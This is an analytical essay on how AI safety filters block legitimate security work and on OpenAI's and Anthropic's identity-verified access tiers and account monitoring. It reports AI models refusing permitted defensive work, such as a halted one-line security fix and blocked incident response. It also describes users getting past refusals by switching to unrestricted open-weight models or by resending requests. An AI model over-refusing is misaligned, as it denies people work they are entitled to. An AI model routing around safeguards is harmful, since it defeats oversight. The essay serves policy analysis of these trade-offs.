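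In August, David Bianco of Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, used the Hugging Face incident to illustrate what he called the "safety penalty", the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security work. His example doesn't come from Cisco's own customers, so it shouldn't count as a second incident. Bianco describes the refused work only as a "forensic request". He also says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, whereas Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay and was pleased with how fast the analysis went.

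Bianco gives no figures for how common such refusals are, and advises security teams to measure their own refusal rates. He also recommends that they control a model that won't refuse, for instance a smaller unrestricted one that automatically receives every refused request. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in how companies spend their security budgets. Hugging Face has a more direct interest, since open-weight models are central to its business. It nevertheless wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and recommended only that defenders have an alternative ready before an attack.

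OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the incident, apparently without affecting defenders. Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that the company paused some internal work, isolated its tests more strictly from the internet and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model. These measures all concern how OpenAI develops and tests models, so they would not make it easier or harder for a customer to get help with a security question.

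### Researchers who moved to open-weight models

Some researchers meet refusals in their everyday work, not just in emergencies like Hugging Face's. TechCrunch interviewed several of them in July 2026. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) retells the interviews in French, and Antipov retells them in Russian. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained that answers were inconsistent and that limits changed almost from one day to the next, even within the programmes that relax refusals for verified users. In Antipov's version, the same request might get a detailed answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on a third.

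If a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same request from the same user, that variation can't be separating attackers from defenders. It mainly slows both of them down. If a model refused a message at random half the time, someone who sent it three times would get at least one answer in seven cases out of eight.

Thompson said this pushes serious researchers towards open-weight models such as GLM, which they can run without approval. A researcher at a smartphone component maker, who didn't have verified access, said Anthropic's tools became almost useless once they detected security work.

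Secrecy was another reason for moving to local models. Paolo Stagno is chief technology officer of Crowdfense, a company that buys and sells undisclosed software flaws. His team uses the leading commercial models to work out how programs function, but prefers local models for finding flaws and writing exploits because it doesn't want to send valuable secrets to another company. Hugging Face also saw an advantage in keeping the attacker's data and the stolen passwords on its own systems. Better refusals wouldn't bring back users who had left to protect their secrets.

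Some of these researchers weren't defenders in the sense of people who repair software. A company that sells flaws may never tell the program's maintainer about them, so refusing to help it write an exploit isn't obviously a mistake. Not everyone felt hindered, either. Giuseppe Cali, another researcher, used AI only to understand code and build supporting tools, and looked for the flaws himself.

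The move to open-weight models also limits what a refusal can achieve. An attacker can often get a trigger from a model like GLM-5.1, so refusing to provide one does little, though refusing to write an exploit may still withhold something the attacker can't easily get elsewhere. Once users have moved, the original company can no longer record what they do or notice patterns over time.

### A repair that stopped halfway

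The blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) describes a refusal that interrupted the find–fix–verify loop. In November 2026, after news of a hacking incident in Estonia, a software developer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. Claude Code found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix. The developer told it to go ahead, but Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work.

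The developer turned to GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, hosted in the European Union. It showed that the flaw was real, helped to fix it and checked that the fix worked. Claude had completed only the first step of this process.

This is about the worst place to stop for a company that wants to help defenders more than attackers, because an intruder with a stolen copy of the code would already have learned where the flaw was and wouldn't have wanted the repair. In this case the developer could presumably have written the one-line fix by hand, but a more complicated flaw would have left the product's owner with a known weakness and no tested fix. According to *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, a safeguard's reaction can itself point defenders to a flaw.

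Anthropic classes fixing a known flaw as a benign use that should be open to everyone, so the block may have been a filter error. But techtipsy doesn't say exactly what the agent was doing when it stopped. It may have been trying to confirm the flaw before changing the code, and Anthropic does restrict attempts to confirm flaws. The post is angry, though its author has no obvious commercial stake.

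When somebody publishes a proof of concept for a flaw in widely used software, the developer also asks Claude whether an attacker could adapt it for use against the product. The developer complained that Claude would refuse and suggest an older model, which also tended to refuse. The developer could have applied to Anthropic for verified access, but objected to waiting several working days and handing over an identity document for permission to protect their own service.

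## Access rules based on verified identity and account history

Requests for an identity document, like the one the developer objected to, are fairly new. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began checking who their security users were and refusing fewer requests from those who passed. In 2025, Anthropic had already exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking whether their organisations were legitimate and how well they protected information.

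The academic case for such schemes is older. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that developers should keep powerful models on their own servers and let people use them through a controlled interface, because a developer can't restrict a copy that somebody else runs. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Ee, Covino and colleagues applied a similar idea to hacking, which they called differential access: shaping who gets new capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. They would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the riskiest by default, giving defenders priority even for those. In 2026, Linder and colleagues suggested a version of the same idea, with looser content limits for verified users. The case for these schemes depends on developers being able to recognise defenders and on attackers being unable to get the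 same help elsewhere.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started its scheme in February 2026 because restrictions meant to stop attackers had also slowed people working in good faith, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and organisations could ask for an invitation to use more permissive models. Even trusted users could not use the models to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission.

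In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" for access, such as identity checks, and said that the company shouldn't decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, at first for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained that first version mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable. The full version, released in June, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, nearly four points more than GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI.

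The current tiers date from August, when OpenAI added two levels of access, Blue and Red, to Daybreak, its set of security products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models at the time. The table shows the rules OpenAI now states for some of the models.

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
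|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Main uses | Code review, patching | Assessing flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
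| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

An individual with Blue access who switches from GPT-6 Sol to Astra loses the benefit of being verified, even for the same request. OpenAI evidently considers proof of identity sufficient for some models but not for stronger ones. It says it is working to make Astra refuse Blue users less often.

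GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, has the tightest access rules. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as Critical, the top level in its risk framework. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model turned 948 Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, links the small initial group of customers to fears that the model could be misused.

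OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key whose credential nobody can copy to another device. Organisations describe their security work and the tasks they need help with. OpenAI also weighs the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which seems far less objective than the criteria it promised in April. If it turns somebody down, its support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it.

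After approval, the looser rules apply only once an administrator has enabled Daybreak for particular people or projects and the user has turned it on for the request. These steps limit what a careless colleague can do and keep the looser rules from reaching the company's customers, whom Daybreak doesn't cover.

Daybreak does not change a customer's data settings. Customers who want OpenAI to keep no record of their traffic must arrange that separately, and OpenAI warned in April that it might limit such arrangements for its more permissive models. To use GPT-6 Cyber, these customers must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. Every organisation that uses the model through OpenAI's API must also connect from approved IP addresses.

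### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic launched its scheme in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code to find interesting patterns in some new settings for git, a tool that tracks changes to code. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, and the error message pointed to an application form for verified access.

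Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) split the scheme into three tiers in October and acknowledged that the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Anthropic's current terms are as follows.

| Tier | Work it opens | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
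| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The first row overlaps with Anthropic's rules for Fable 5. Those rules classed incident response and malware analysis as benign uses, which Fable's filter was not supposed to block. A few months later, Anthropic listed both as work that verified access opens up, and warned that its filters might interrupt malware analysis on ordinary accounts. Either Anthropic changed which uses it meant to block, or its filters never matched its rules. Hugging Face's blocked investigation was also incident response.

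Individuals who apply for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team has to show that the company runs a real security programme, that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test, and that the team has relevant certifications or has published its work. An established testing firm can instead show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

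These checks cover, among other things, who authorised the work, which Anthropic said a classifier couldn't determine from a prompt. But a team goes through them in advance. When an agent later runs a particular test, nobody at Anthropic checks that the client agreed to it.

Anthropic also requires everyone in the scheme to let it retain their data, unless their organisation already has an exemption. Its earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose data the company didn't keep. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the retained data in cloud systems they control. The scheme loosens the models' filters without removing them, although *Cybersécurité et IA*, by LeMagIT, describes specialists as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for unfiltered models.

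### One request on three kinds of account

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows the answers that different accounts got to the same request. The request was for a proof of concept with a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used web software. The flaw had been public for five months, and the stated purpose of the request was to check that a repair had worked.

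On an ordinary account, either the provider blocked the request or the model declined to write the exploit and offered ways to find affected versions and detect attacks. On a verified account, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live website. The verified account's model declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the top tier at the time, wrote a program to do this and tested it on the practice server. The request named a website but didn't say who owned it, and the published answer shows no ownership check like the one AWS requires for its testing agent.

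Moving from an ordinary account to a verified one was therefore the important step for the request to confirm a flaw. The top tier added the ability to act on somebody's running system. Anthropic's tiers would probably treat the photo viewer's maintainer the same way. A request from an ordinary account might be blocked, while Defense Access includes confirming flaws. The maintainer would need Red Team Access only if the work turned into exploit development, which could happen immediately with a flaw like Lunary's.

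This is a single example that OpenAI chose itself. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, gives the share of requests that each model completed in a broader test. The requests were advanced, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
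| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes OpenAI's outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it raised completions by only half a point. The model itself had also been trained to refuse, and it kept refusing even when OpenAI knew who was asking. Users got answers by switching to a model that OpenAI had trained to comply. Blue access should make more difference for simpler requests, because filters accounted for nearly all the refusals when Saebo and colleagues asked closed models for proofs of concept.

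The jump to 95% doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber is better at recognising defenders. The test has no matching requests from attackers, and an attacker who obtained a Red account would presumably get a similar completion rate. At this level, almost all of the separation between defenders and attackers happens before anyone sends a request.

### What the companies watch after approval

Both companies verify users only once or occasionally, so they also monitor what accounts do. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, summarises the layers of safeguards around GPT-5.6. One set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause an answer for a further check. Another quickly flags conversations about hacking or biology and passes them to a slower model, which determines whether the answer breaks the rules. Enforcement against the user's account is a separate layer.

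After a flag, OpenAI may slow or block a request, send it to a weaker fallback model, or temporarily limit the user's access, even if the user is approved. Anthropic checks the data it retains for misuse and by default has people review the automated flags. It may then narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its own discretion. Its verified tiers aren't generally available through Amazon's Bedrock service, because Bedrock doesn't yet support that human review.

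Human review makes more sense for verified users than for everyone, partly because there are fewer of them. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of users, staff would have to review about 100 false alarms among 10,000 verified users, which is tedious but possible, and about 100,000 among 10 million ordinary accounts. Automatically suspending every flagged account would shut out those 100 defenders along with any attackers.

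Neither company publishes its thresholds or says how much of an account's history a monitor considers at once. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a monitor would mistake a maintainer who confirms 30 flaws in a week for an attacker collecting exploits.

### The rules that remain

Both companies still have rules about what verified users can request, which suggests that verifying identity is not enough. The rules have changed as the tiers developed.

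Anthropic's earlier rules set limits by technique. Anthropic could relax the filter for high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but an ordinary application couldn't unlock prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. Most of the activities it now bans in every tier are kinds of damage: destroying data or devices on a large scale, knocking services offline, causing physical harm, committing extortion and interfering with elections. This newer list doesn't name malware development, which the rules for Fable 5 prohibited for everyone, and Red Team Access covers building offensive tools. Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete, though, so it may still block a good deal of malware.

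These bans depend on the kind of help requested. A professional tester needs exploits all the time but almost never needs to destroy a client's data, so Anthropic can refuse to help with destroying data without judging whether the tester is honest. It also bans any request with a stated malicious purpose, but that rule catches only people who disclose their purpose.

In OpenAI's May example, the limit for the middle level of access depended on the target. The model would help a verified account build an exploit and test it on a practice server, but it refused when the target was live. This protects third parties from a user's mistakes and from an agent that strays from its task. It gives much less protection against a verified user who means harm, because that user already has the exploit and can run it without the model.

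OpenAI allows even more in the Red tier. In the May post, it listed credential theft among the things its safeguards would keep blocking for trusted users. In August, it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber answering a request for a tool that gets around a Mac's protection for stored secrets and reads a browser's cookies, which can let somebody into the owner's accounts. Penetration testers demonstrate this on machines they have permission to attack, but thieves do it too, and the code would be much the same. OpenAI's abuse policy distinguishes them by intent and authorisation, which the request doesn't show.

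Some of the remaining refusals involve guesswork. OpenAI tells approved customers that a safety message may appear because a request seemed "too ambiguous to safely complete". The message about captions posed the same problem, and checking these customers' identities has not removed it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newest model, which is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should prevent some accidents but not deliberate misuse.

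### What the schemes are evidence of

Two companies that can see their users' requests concluded, within a few months of each other, that rules about requests were stopping too many defenders and that knowing the user would help. Checking users costs money and slows down sales, so the companies probably believed this. Their belief is some evidence that the checks work, but not proof.

Neither company has published how many applicants it rejects, how often it wrongly blocks verified users, or how many verified users it has caught misusing a model. In April OpenAI said it was expanding its scheme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, but those were planned numbers, not a count of approvals. Both companies admit that approved users still meet unwanted blocks. The closest figure to a rate for these blocks comes from OpenAI's August test, in which GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%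 of advanced requests of the kind its approved users were supposed to be able to make. Outsiders cannot tell whether a scheme with 10,000 users has let in one attacker or 200.

Another explanation for the timing is that the companies tightened the filters on ordinary accounts as the models got better at hacking, and the defenders they shut out needed another way to get access. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber the same capability rating as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the change in August was in who got access. On this reading, the schemes are as much evidence of how cautious the general filters had become as of any limit on what a request can reveal. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that could reliably infer intent from a request would have had less reason to tighten its filters on everyone.

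### Objections and replies

The schemes may exclude honest defenders for reasons unrelated to their conduct. They arguably favour large organisations. Both companies keep their upper tiers for organisations, so a freelance penetration tester can't apply for them. Anthropic has a route for small testing firms without a formal accreditation, but the firm must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and provide proof of recent work. Location also matters, because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access.

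The companies can answer that the lower tiers cover most of what a small defender needs. The photo viewer's maintainer could apply to either as an individual, and Anthropic's two-day target is shorter than the several working days techtipsy complained about. For harder work, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) offers access through approved security firms, which run the models for their customers and keep the access themselves. That suits a hospital with a budget for consultants but does little for an unpaid maintainer, who also needs a paid plan just to apply.

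Some people have been unable to apply for access because of the tools they use. In June 2026, a developer of security software wrote in *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, that Anthropic's filter had made Cursor nearly unusable. Anthropic's form sent Cursor users back to Cursor, which offered no way to apply. Anthropic now accepts applications through outside platforms if the platform supports the scheme.

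The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. A defender hands over a passport or similar document, then leaves a record of work that may include unpatched flaws, a client's code or passwords recovered from a break-in. That record would be very useful to anyone who stole it. The companies' best reply is that without it they could judge only the current request, and would have to refuse more. Anthropic's plan to leave the data on systems the customer controls would reduce the risk of one large theft while still allowing checks. That may not be enough to reassure researchers who switched to open-weight models to protect trade secrets.

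An attacker can also gain access to a verified account. The activist who attacked European political parties through Claude used only keys stolen from ordinary accounts. Most of the new security rules address this risk. OpenAI's physical security keys make a stolen password much less useful. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026, and organisations applying for Red Team Access must attest that they use company-controlled devices and run background checks.

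These checks do little about a verified person who turns to crime or was a criminal all along. The intruder linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned bug bounties, and bug-bounty hunters are among the people Anthropic invites to apply for Defense Access. Requiring a real name and a photo should deter some such people, because they would be easier to find afterwards. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It didn't say how many accounts were affected. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

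The last objection is that anyone can download an open-weight model without proving their identity. In February, OpenAI predicted that many models with hacking skills, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available. As with refusals, this weakens the case for identity checks on triggers more than on exploits. A company that demands identification before confirming a flaw delays an honest maintainer but barely delays an intruder with an open-weight model. But nobody can download GPT-6 Cyber, so an identity check on its exploits still matters, at least until open-weight models catch up.
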